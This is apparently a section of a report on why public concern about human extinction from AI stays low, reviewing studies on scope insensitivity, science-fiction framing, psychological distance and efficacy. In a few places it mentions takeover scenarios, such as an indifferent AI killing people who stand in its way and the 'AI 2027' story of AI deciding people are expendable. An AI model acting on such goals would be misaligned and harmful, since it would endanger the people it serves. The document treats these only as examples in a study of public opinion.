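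Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, found that the amount people allocate to saving lives rises more slowly as the number of lives grows. Twenty-five people in Britain imagined being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several flood-protection projects. They gave an average of £13,175 to save one person in the UK, and about £7 per person to save a group of over 10,000. The £7 mostly reflects the budget, which allowed at most about £9 per person for a group that large. The results for small groups are more informative because only two or three participants reached the limit. Participants gave £2,972 per person to save five people and £721 per person to save 32. In total, they gave about 1.75 times as much to save 32 people as to save one.

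### One child or eight

A more pessimistic theory, compassion fade, holds that concern can fall as the number of lives at stake rises. According to *Pseudoinefficacy*, people affected by numbing may value two lives at less than twice the value of one, but under compassion fade they can value two lives less than *one*. Slovic (2006), in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, took his title from Mother Teresa's remark, "If I look at the mass I will never act." If compassion fade were generally true, the death of everybody could move people less than the death of one child.

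In an influential 2005 study, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked Israeli students to contribute toward an expensive drug that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. The students gave more for a single child with a name and a photograph than for the group.

Findings like this have not replicated well. When researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, they offered an average of about $3 out of an imaginary $5 whether the money would help one child or eight, and their distress and sympathy didn't differ either. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. A related claim is that people give more to an identified person than to statistical victims. Maier and colleagues repeated a classic experiment on this and found no support for it, according to *Sympathy and callousness*,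 an entry in FORRT's database of replications. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* lists the effect among the popular claims that don't survive scrutiny.

Some evidence of declining concern remains. In the brain-scanning part of their study, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler showed 25 participants short headlines about real people in danger. Brain responses to people at risk in the UK weakened as their number rose. Responses to possible losses of lottery credits grew with the amount, so the participants were evidently taking in the numbers. But the sample was small, and a weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean weaker concern.

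The failed replications undermine the idea that large numbers actively put people off, but they don't show that people are sensitive to scope. Participants offered $3 for one child and $3 for eight, which suggests little or no sensitivity, although the $5 limit left little room to offer more.

They also raise doubts about whether a lack of feeling is what limits giving. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a victim made people feel more but didn't make them willing to give more, and in one experiment they offered less. Asking people what they would give to one child before asking about the whole group raised donations without making them feel more. This technique, called unit asking, is also one of the few that hold up, according to UK Fundraising's report. It seems to work by prompting people to multiply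 the amount they would give one child by the number of children.

### Extinction and near-extinction

People can judge extinction by the number of deaths and also by the loss of whatever humanity might have gone on to do. Schubert, Caviola and Faber separated the two in their experiments, which began with questions to 183 Americans about extinction on its own. Seventy-eight percent called it bad. On seven-point scales with a midpoint of 4, participants averaged 6.0 for how strongly extinction needs to be prevented and 5.4 for whether funding prevention matters more than funding things like education and health care.

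The researchers then asked 1,251 British people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order said which step down was bigger. Only 23% chose the step from 80% to 100%, and the researchers describe this group as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other participants saw altered versions, in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, or a short text reminded them that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In a "utopia" version, survivors' descendants went on to enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran only the basic and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important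 cause.

| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Going from no deaths to 80% kills four times as many people as going from 80% to 100%, so the basic result isn't evidence of numbing. If anything, the researchers propose the opposite. They think people feel so strongly for the victims that they overlook the lost future, which would explain why more people noticed it when the victims were zebras. The sterilization result should have supported this explanation too, but among Americans the increase was too small to rule out chance.

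A reminder of a few sentences can shift a large share of people, though the wording of this one was fairly leading. Even then, half of the British participants and most of the Americans thought the step to 80% was bigger. Only the promise of a utopia produced a clear majority for the opposite view, and the 183 Americans in the opening study expected a future only about as good as the present. So some of the disagreement with people who work on existential risk may be about how good the future will be.

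Ordinary people may also value humanity's survival for its own sake. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that people preferred a small human population that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter-lived one.

### Sixth out of eight

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how extinction compares with everyday problems, and the answers resemble those in the AI polls. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transportation and car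 crashes ranked lower.

A belief that human extinction is very unlikely doesn't explain people's low concern about it. In a sample of 185 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. When asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become the top priority, they gave a median answer of 30%. In a Chinese sample of 143, the figures were 15% and 40%. Someone who multiplied deaths by probability would be unlikely to set the threshold that high, since a 30% chance of losing all 8 billion people amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths.

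In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Then all of them answered the same question about extinction. The median answer for extinction was 9.5% among those who had considered the city first and 20% among the rest, so people do take account of the larger number when they have a smaller one to compare it with. But the comparison had no detectable effect on how they divided limited resources between extinction and current problems.

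Participants who spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected values gave extinction the same priority as an untrained group did. They also thought extinction was less likely, with a median estimate of 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

Coleman and colleagues' own data give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favor the current issue) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction), the group that saw no city scenario averaged +0.54, while the untrained group, which answered much the same question two months apart from the first, averaged −0.68. If small differences in wording or in the sample can move the average by more than a point, priorities aren't very fixed, and the interventions may just not have affected whatever determines them. One candidate is a moral preference for relieving suffering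 that is already happening, which Coleman and colleagues say they didn't examine rigorously.

### The respondent dies too

The lives at stake in these experiments were those of birds, refugees or sick children, not the participants' own. But most participants in Coleman and colleagues' research assumed that extinction would kill every living person, which would include themselves and their families. Someone who felt no difference between a million deaths and a billion would still have a selfish reason to prevent extinction.

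The strength of that reason depends on the probability. A 40-year-old American already has around a 3% chance of dying within ten years, so a 1% risk from AI over the same period would be a serious addition, comparable to a worrying medical diagnosis. But many people live with risks of that size without campaigning about them, and numbness to the other 8 billion deaths could explain why they don't do more about this one. Numbness is a much weaker explanation for the quarter of voters in *The Argument*'s poll who thought extinction from AI was likely and still left AI out of their top two issues. Someone who expects AI to kill them has a strong reason to care, however many others would die too. These voters may expect extinction to happen long after they are gone, think nothing can stop it, or not quite believe what they told the pollster.

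Scope insensitivity also can't explain why AI worries fewer people than some other possible causes of human extinction. Every danger on YouGov's 2023 list ended in extinction, so the death toll was the same, yet concern ranged from 25% for aliens to 66% for nuclear weapons, with AI at 46%.

No experiment seems to have varied the death toll or the probability of an AI disaster and measured whether concern changed, so nobody yet knows whether people told that AI might kill everyone would be more concerned than people told that it might kill a thousand. Surveys about AI usually ask people to estimate a probability instead. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for instance, asked the audience at a Harvard event how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers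 who had answered a similar question in 2023. Coleman and colleagues' experiments included AI only as one example in a list, alongside nuclear war, an asteroid and an engineered pandemic.

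## Does the resemblance to science fiction make the warnings easier to dismiss?

A popular explanation for why AI worries Americans less than nuclear war does is that extinction by AI sounds like the plot of a film. People who hear "AI could kill everyone" might think of *The Terminator* and dismiss the warning. Films might also give people a wrong picture of the danger, typically an army of robots with guns. Or they might make the danger easier to imagine and so raise concern, in which case the public would worry even less without them.

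A mistaken picture of AI risk could raise or lower concern. Someone who expects armed robots may be frightened for a bad reason, or may worry less after noticing that nobody has a robot army.

### "It's science fiction"

Some people do dismiss the warnings as science fiction. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, warned policymakers not to let frightening stories about AI drive policy, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*. Huang called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and described the future in such stories as "just not true — it's science fiction". He was equally scornful of the prediction that AI will destroy half of American jobs, which is not a common science fiction plot, so he may have used the term to mean little more than "false". Huang also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia would lose sales if fear slowed the adoption of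 AI. He suggested that some companies have their own motive for talking about safety, which is the hope of winning favorable regulation.

ITIF (2016), a Washington think tank, had made the same argument ten years earlier. It told policymakers not to learn about technology from science fiction films, and attributed warnings about losing control of AI to "paranoia about evil machines". As evidence that such claims influence the public, it cited a survey in which 22% of American adults said they were afraid of AI. ITIF was therefore assuming that fiction makes people more afraid of AI, while using the association with fiction to reassure policymakers.

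In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, "Terminator" was also shorthand for a misunderstanding about AI risk. *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity* (Shulman, 2026) relayed an explanation from *The Wall Street Journal* that people who fear extinction rarely imagine robots hunting humans down. A few paragraphs later, the article compares another possible outcome, in which people gradually hand everything over to machines, to *WALL-E*. It is apparently hard to explain the risk without referring to films, even when correcting a film comparison.

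### When is it reasonable to reject a claim as absurd?

Yudkowsky discussed this kind of dismissal in a 2007 blog post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. The absurdity heuristic treats a claim as less likely to be true the less it resembles ordinary experience. It usually works, since most things that sound absurd are false, but Yudkowsky described three situations in which it fails. A person may know the underlying laws and be able to calculate, for example, that a helium balloon will rise even though most objects fall. A person may have good abstract evidence but ignore it because the conclusion looks silly. Or familiar patterns may not last, which he thought was usually true of the future several decades away. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced fraud accusations partly for saying that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic by radio, which it did two years later.

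Yudkowsky concluded that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by ruling out whatever sounded absurd. Commenters objected that he had picked the absurd ideas that came true and left out the ones that didn't.

Some arithmetic suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose ten predictions sound absurd and one of them comes true. One way to score forecasters is to multiply the probabilities they gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives every prediction a 1% chance scores 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.009. One who says "I don't know", meaning 50% each time, scores 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, roughly a ninth as high. The 1% forecaster does worse than the undecided one only if more than about 15% of absurd-sounding predictions come true. But a forecaster who gives every prediction no chance scores zero as soon as one comes true.

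So a claim's strangeness is evidence against it, but doesn't justify refusing to consider it. Strangeness also doesn't settle much about extinction from AI, where even a 1% chance would matter a great deal. Because strangeness alone isn't enough to put the chance far below 1%, anyone who does so needs an argument about AI itself.

### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky described a different mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They didn't think the films were prophecies, but they would ask whether AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing something that had happened on another planet. He wrote that the movie was "available" to them even though they didn't believe it.

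Films are bad evidence partly because writers choose events for their dramatic value. Yudkowsky quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, since they wouldn't be much fun to watch. A story also has to settle every detail without giving the probabilities. If a plot depends on five uncertain details, each with an even chance of being right given the ones before it, it has about a 3% chance of coming true. So a skeptic who says that *The Matrix* won't happen is almost certainly correct, but has learned very little about the danger, which includes every other way AI could go wrong.

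The same reasoning applies to people who believe the warnings. Someone who fears AI because of *The Terminator* has no evidence either, and the stories that worried researchers tell call for the same caution. Shulman's article mentions a machine that turns everyone into paper clips, and "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI systems eventually decide that people are expendable. Such stories may illustrate an argument well, but their vividness doesn't make it more likely to be true. Yudkowsky admitted that he had once treated fiction as evidence himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that Vinge didn't expect brain implants to increase intelligence much, Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character didn't exist.

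Films differ from the warnings in consistent ways. *Position* (2024) cites a study of the 134 highest-rated science fiction films on IMDb, in which 74 of 108 AI robots had a human shape. In the usual plot, humans look down on self-aware machines that want to survive, and the machines then threaten humanity. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) contrasts the malevolent AI of *The Terminator* with the indifferent AI that serious writers emphasize. An indifferent system would kill people because they were in the way of some other goal, and it would need neither hatred nor a body. Fiction isn't always wrong about this, and the same work praises *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* for their subtler machines.

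### Two presidents at Camp David

Despite all this, films get the credit for moving two American presidents to act. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened. In the film, a teenager hacks into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defense command, and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan recounted the plot the next Wednesday at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles and arms talks. He asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Some of the members of Congress there suppressed smiles. A week later Vessey told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and meetings led to the first presidential directive on computer security, in September 1984.

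The sequence of events is well supported, since Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, drew on interviews with participants and documents from Reagan's presidential library. It is less clear how much difference the film made. The computer scientist Willis Ware, whom the screenwriters consulted, had warned about network security in 1967. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer, knew the field well and later drafted the directive. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) opens with advances in microelectronics as its reason for acting, though a presidential directive would be unlikely to cite a film. *WarGames* most likely led Reagan to ask about a problem that specialists already understood.

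In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, acknowledges that it weighed on Reagan's mind. He denies that films influenced Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, as some people claim the television film *The Day After* did, but his denial doesn't cover computer security. In the same article, the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston says that congressional committees watched clips from *WarGames* while considering the first federal laws against hacking.

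The directive gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, control over the security of government computers. Congress took much of that role away from the agency in 1987, as EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* explains. According to Kaplan, the issue then disappeared from high-level politics for years.

The evidence that *Mission: Impossible* influenced AI policy is much weaker. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that Joe Biden had watched *Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, before signing an executive order on AI safety that October. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that "if he hadn't already been concerned", he "saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later, Fortune (2023) quoted the same remark but wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order. But Reed's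 remark implies that Biden was already worried. The order followed months of meetings, and Biden was questioning campaigners about AI in June, before the film came out. Boak and O'Brien trace one of his priorities, the labeling of AI-generated material, to false images and cloned voices that Biden had seen and heard for himself.

*WarGames* is thus the better example of fiction making a danger imaginable, though the smiles around the table are slight evidence that fiction also invites ridicule. Vessey's answer overcame that ridicule because his staff could find out within a week whether a hacker could get into a military computer. Nobody can check that quickly whether a future AI would escape human control, so an official who raised the possibility after watching a film might not be taken seriously.

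### Experiments on ordinary viewers

Reagan, a former actor, may not have been a typical viewer. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on science fiction and attitudes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. As they explain in Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinions of the weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's opinions.

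Neither the label nor the reminder of films significantly changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter call that effect strong without giving its size. It is also hard to interpret, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions but not how many films people had watched. The overall result does not rule out a small effect, because with 500 people in each half, a difference of less than about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question could not be distinguished from chance.

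The experiment is usually relevant to the worry that fiction frightens people, but it is also relevant to whether fiction makes warnings seem ridiculous. If "killer robots" sounded silly, the label should have made people take the objections to these weapons less seriously, and it didn't. Carpenter found in an earlier survey that the label didn't change support for a campaign to ban the weapons either, though she thought it affected media coverage. People seem to respond to the weapons themselves. In Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

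Studies of robots even hint that films can reassure people. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reported a preliminary finding that people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. Green's *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* describes a study of 379 Americans aged 60 to 86 in which familiarity with film robots seemed to ease fear, although *The Terminator* was among the films they named most often. But people who like robots probably choose to watch films about them, and someone can like robots and still fear that AI will cause extinction.

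Evidence about AI itself comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Even so, 50 of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Asked to imagine a very bad future, students described machine dictatorships and civil wars between humans and robots. They found good futures much harder to describe, and often described only better household appliances.

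The students could easily imagine these disasters, but that did not mean they expected them to happen. Most thought science fiction held some truth but greatly exaggerated it, while two thought it highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The students typically put the extreme outcomes a century or two away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed excessively negative. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots, but they infer this from the interviews and didn't test it.

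Some vivid depictions of a risk can change opinions. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to create personalized simulations of two policy risks, cuts to science funding and poor satellite cybersecurity. Compared with reading a short written scenario, the satellite simulation shifted attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 70% of the comparison group. The other simulation shifted them by only 0.16, possibly because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which gets about 30 times as much news coverage. Some participants rejected what they saw, and since one of them found even a 14-month wait for medical care unrealistic, people could surely find a robot war far-fetched too.

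Of the three claims, the evidence best supports the one that fiction gives people the wrong picture of the danger. Most of the images people have of an AI disaster come from films, which leave out the quiet, indifferent systems that researchers fear. Fiction also makes the danger imaginable, but there is little evidence that this makes people more concerned, apart from devoted fans and perhaps one president. Huang and ITIF were plausibly trying to discredit the warnings by associating them with fiction, but there is little evidence that this works on the public. Nor does an association with films discredit every danger. Hollywood has made plenty of films about nuclear war and pandemics, and both worry Americans more than AI does, presumably because people know that bombs and viruses have killed on a large scale.

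Familiarity with AI might therefore weaken the films' influence, as it apparently did among the Budapest students. Those interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on science fiction and more on their own experience. But their worries were mostly about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions, and extinction was not prominent.

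## Does the danger seem too far away?

The Budapest students who could picture a war between humans and machines typically put it a century or two away. Someone who accepts that AI could kill everyone, but only long after their grandchildren have died, has little reason to write to a politician about it. Campaigners have often used a psychological theory about how distance changes the way people think to explain why people don't act on climate change. Applied to AI, the theory implies people would respond if the danger felt near.

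### Weddings and extinctions

*Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) describes four ways something can be far from a person's immediate experience. It can be far off in time, far away in space, happen to other people, or be unlikely to happen. The further away it is, the more abstractly people think about it. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year before the wedding, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

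The theory can explain weak concern about AI only if abstract things move people less, and it doesn't clearly include that claim. According to *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, the theory predicts that bringing a danger closer will change how people make decisions, but not that this alone will make them more willing to act. Distance might even make them more willing, because people who think abstractly may pay more attention to their principles and less to the inconvenience of following them.

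The theory's basic claim, that distance makes people think abstractly, is also in doubt. Calderon and colleagues tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, using a questionnaire that offers an abstract and a concrete description of everyday activities, such as "getting organized" or "writing things down" for making a list. In the original experiment on time, people who imagined doing these things next year chose more abstract descriptions than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, enough to put the average person in the "next year" group above about 82% of the "tomorrow" group. In the repeat it was 0.08, which puts that person above about 53%. Distance in space and likelihood had no detectable effect. Social distance at first appeared to make people think less abstractly, but this disappeared once the researchers corrected for a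 flaw in the questionnaire. The study didn't measure worry or action, and its results for everyday activities may not apply to human extinction. Distance could still weaken concern, but probably not by making people think abstractly.

Extinction from AI is an odd case for the theory because two of the four distances, spatial and social, hardly apply. It would happen everywhere and to everyone, so a person who accepts the premise can't think of it as happening only in another country or only to strangers. A smaller disaster, such as an AI-designed virus that breaks out on another continent, could still seem like somebody else's problem. Likelihood does apply, but a person for whom extinction is remote in likelihood just thinks it improbable. They may be right, and calling their view "distance" doesn't make it a bias. The remaining distance to consider is time.

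Sam Harris's comparison with aliens is a reason to doubt that people's concern depends mainly on how soon a danger will arrive. His aliens would arrive in 50 years, much later than the "end of the decade" in Jacob Coxon's warning. If Harris is right that they would alarm people more than AI does, something other than the date must explain it, most likely that the aliens have said they are coming.

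### How soon do people expect advanced AI?

Many Americans expect expert-level and superhuman AI soon. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Forty-nine percent thought AI would reach expert level within two years, and 49% thought it would become superhuman within five. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and it gave respondents short descriptions of these terms before asking, so another pollster might have got later dates.

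However, Americans had short timelines years before ChatGPT was released. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028.

A Swedish survey from 2024, already dated given how fast AI has progressed since, produced very different answers. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) asked 1,026 people whether AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, and if so, when.

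| When Swedes expected it (June–October 2024) | AI does all jobs as well as humans | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 13% | 10% |
| In 11 to 20 years | 10% | 14% |
| In more than 20 years | 5% | 11% |
| Never | 72% | 66% |

Six times as many people said that uncontrollable superintelligence would never happen as said it was more than 20 years away. Most of these Swedes, then, didn't expect the danger at all, rather than expecting it in the distant future. But the question allowed only "will" or "will not", so someone who thought there was a 30% chance would presumably have answered "will not", just like someone who was certain it wouldn't happen. The result is therefore compatible with a good deal of concern.

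The American answers don't fit well with the idea that people neglect AI because they think the technology is far away. About half of adults expected superhuman AI within five years, yet the following summer only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. They could still think the catastrophe is far away, since a person might expect superhuman AI by 2030 and then decades of useful service from it before anything goes badly wrong. Pollsters could learn a lot by asking the quarter of voters who think extinction is likely but rank AI low when they expect it to happen.

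### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The most direct test of whether nearness affects concern about AI dealt with job losses rather than extinction. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, with the year given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the first three groups read that progress in machine learning and robotics could put people out of work in fields such as software, legal work, teaching and nursing. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

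UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the researchers' own summary of their study, reports that shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. If people were unconcerned because the danger seemed far away, the group that read the 2026 forecast should have been the most worried. Taken together, people who read one of the three forecasts were more concerned about unemployment than people who read none, and they expected automation somewhat sooner, but the forecasts had no effect on their policy preferences.

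When the researchers looked at each year separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that a date 36 years away may have seemed more credible than one two years away. If so, bringing a danger closer in time can make it seem less likely, which may cancel out the worry that closeness adds. Campaigners who choose the earliest defensible date would then lose some of the people they hoped to alarm. Alternatively, all three forecasts may have had a small effect, and only the 2060 effect happened to be large enough to detect. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of a sixth of a standard deviation, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

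The experiment is also an imperfect test of nearness, because participants who read "2026" but didn't believe it never felt that the danger was near. It is good evidence about what happens when people are told that a danger is close, which a campaign can do, but weaker evidence about what happens when they believe it.

The results may not carry over to extinction either. The date matters more to a person's own interests when the danger is death. A 60-year-old will probably have died by 2060, so they have little to fear from extinction then but a great deal to fear from extinction in 2030. Most people also have some idea of what unemployment is like and what governments can do about it, and their views on a basic income may depend more on their politics than on any forecast. These differences suggest that an early date would have a stronger effect for extinction than for unemployment. But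 extinction within two years is even harder to believe than mass unemployment within two years, so the warning could also lose more credibility. Researchers including Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have compared warnings about extinction with warnings about AI's other harms, but no experiment seems to have varied the date of extinction alone.

### Polar bears

Climate researchers have argued about distance for much longer. A photograph of a lone polar bear on shrinking ice came to stand for climate change, which seemed to be happening far away and to another species. The remedy was to tell people about floods and heatwaves in their own towns.

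Early evidence seemed to support the idea that people worry less about dangers that feel distant. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, analyzed interviews with 1,822 people in Britain from early 2010. People were more concerned about climate change if they thought it was certain, would come soon, and would affect their own area and people like them. Together, the measures of distance accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern, which is a lot for a survey of attitudes.

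That result is less impressive given how the survey measured distance. Its scale for uncertainty included whether people thought others had exaggerated the seriousness of climate change, and people who thought so would be expected to worry less. The survey also can't show which came first. Feeling that climate change is near may make people worry, but people who already worry may pay more attention to local floods. And one kind of distance had the opposite association, as people who thought developing countries would suffer most were more willing to cut their energy use, perhaps because they wanted to be fair to those countries.

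Most respondents didn't see climate change as especially distant, either. Forty-one percent said Britain was already feeling the effects, and 53% expected their local area to be affected, while 30% didn't. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) found the same thing across the world. Most people in the 27 opinion polls it examined thought climate change was happening now and nearby, as the psychologist Ben Newell explains in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). In 1997, almost half of Americans already believed it had begun.

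They also reviewed 30 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer, and 25 failed to increase people's engagement, according to Malay Mail (2023). This count is crude, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest effect. If nearness had no effect, only one or two of the 30 should have succeeded by chance, but five did. Nearness may therefore work sometimes, or journals may have been more willing to publish the successes. Some of the failures may also resemble the problem with the 2026 forecast. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *‘Going the distance’?*, note that attempts to make climate change feel near often do little to reduce the perceived distance.

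The largest experiment came out after that review. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief that climate change is real and serious the most, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Average belief was already around 86, so it had little room to rise. Participants could also do a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page they completed. Those in the distance group appeared to plant fewer trees than people who had read an unrelated literary passage.

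That may have been because the exercise took a long time and people were tired of the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the 11 methods increased tree planting, but reducing distance was not one of them. Reducing distance therefore had its clearest effect on belief, which least needed strengthening.

In one recent field experiment, describing a danger as nearby changed behavior. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025) describes an experiment with an Australian bank that emailed 12,985 customers in wildfire-prone areas shortly before the 2023 fire season. Half received a general message about protecting their homes, and half received one that named their suburb. Naming the suburb doubled the share who clicked to learn more, from 0.48% (31 people) to 0.96% (62 people), but about 99%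 of both groups did not click. Clicking also doesn't show that people went on to protect their homes, and people may just be more likely to notice an email that mentions where they live.

Still, this kind of message has an advantage over a warning about global warming. Homeowners who prepare for a fire protect their own houses, but one person driving less makes no noticeable difference to the climate. Nearness gives people a selfish reason to act only when acting helps them personally. Extinction from AI is more like global warming in this respect, since nobody can protect just their own household from it.

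### Forecasts and fires

Events can make a danger feel near more convincingly than messages can. The share of Australians who were very concerned about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, which UNSW says was almost certainly linked to the bushfires of 2019–20. Newell doubts that calling this a reduction in psychological distance adds anything. The fires also gave people evidence about how likely such disasters were and how bad they could be, which alone would have made reasonable people more worried. Covid-19 had a similar effect, and people made enormous sacrifices once hospitals were filling. People can't learn from extinction in this way, although they might learn from a smaller AI disaster.

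So people do respond to dangers that have plainly arrived, but they may not respond to being told that a danger is close. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts raised worry a little but didn't raise support for policies. September 2026 was a rougher test of the same idea. After Coxon's warning, stated concern probably rose, but AI didn't become a leading election issue. This fits the experiment, but it can't isolate the effect of nearness, because the warning's source and the publicity may have mattered more than the date.

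Climate change also shows that people can think a danger is near and still rank it low. For decades most people have seen it as happening here and now, yet in June 2026 only 6% of American voters named the environment and climate change as one of the country's two biggest issues. Human extinction from AI could be different, because more people may think of it as remote and could still come to see it as near. But the best guess from the climate research is that seeing it as near would strengthen belief and worry much more than it would change priorities or behavior.

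Repeating that the public sees a danger as distant may even do harm. Anne van Valkengoed, who led the climate review, told Grist that this myth could be one reason people underestimate how much others care about the climate. Newell worries that people who think others are putting the problem off will see less point in acting themselves. Repeating the claim about AI could have the same effect, given that half of Americans expect superhuman systems within five years.

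Newell would rather see campaigns strengthen people's belief that they can act and that their actions will be effective. For climate change, he suggests making it easier and cheaper to drive less or eat more plants, along with subsidies and international agreements. The equivalent of driving less is harder to identify for someone worried about AI.

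## Do people hold back because they think nothing can be done?

After Jacob Coxon's warning spread, an arts reporter asked a friend who covers AI what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and the friend had no good answer. Coxon had not named a law to support or a project to shut down, as Forlini complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). He addressed his main appeal to other AI researchers.

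A worried person may do nothing for at least four reasons. Fatalists think the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. People with low efficacy think somebody could change it, but don't see how they could themselves. Free-riders think a large campaign would work equally well with or without them. Others avoid the subject because they can't bear to think about it. Different things would persuade each group to act. A promising treaty might persuade a fatalist but not a free-rider, who could still leave the campaigning to others.

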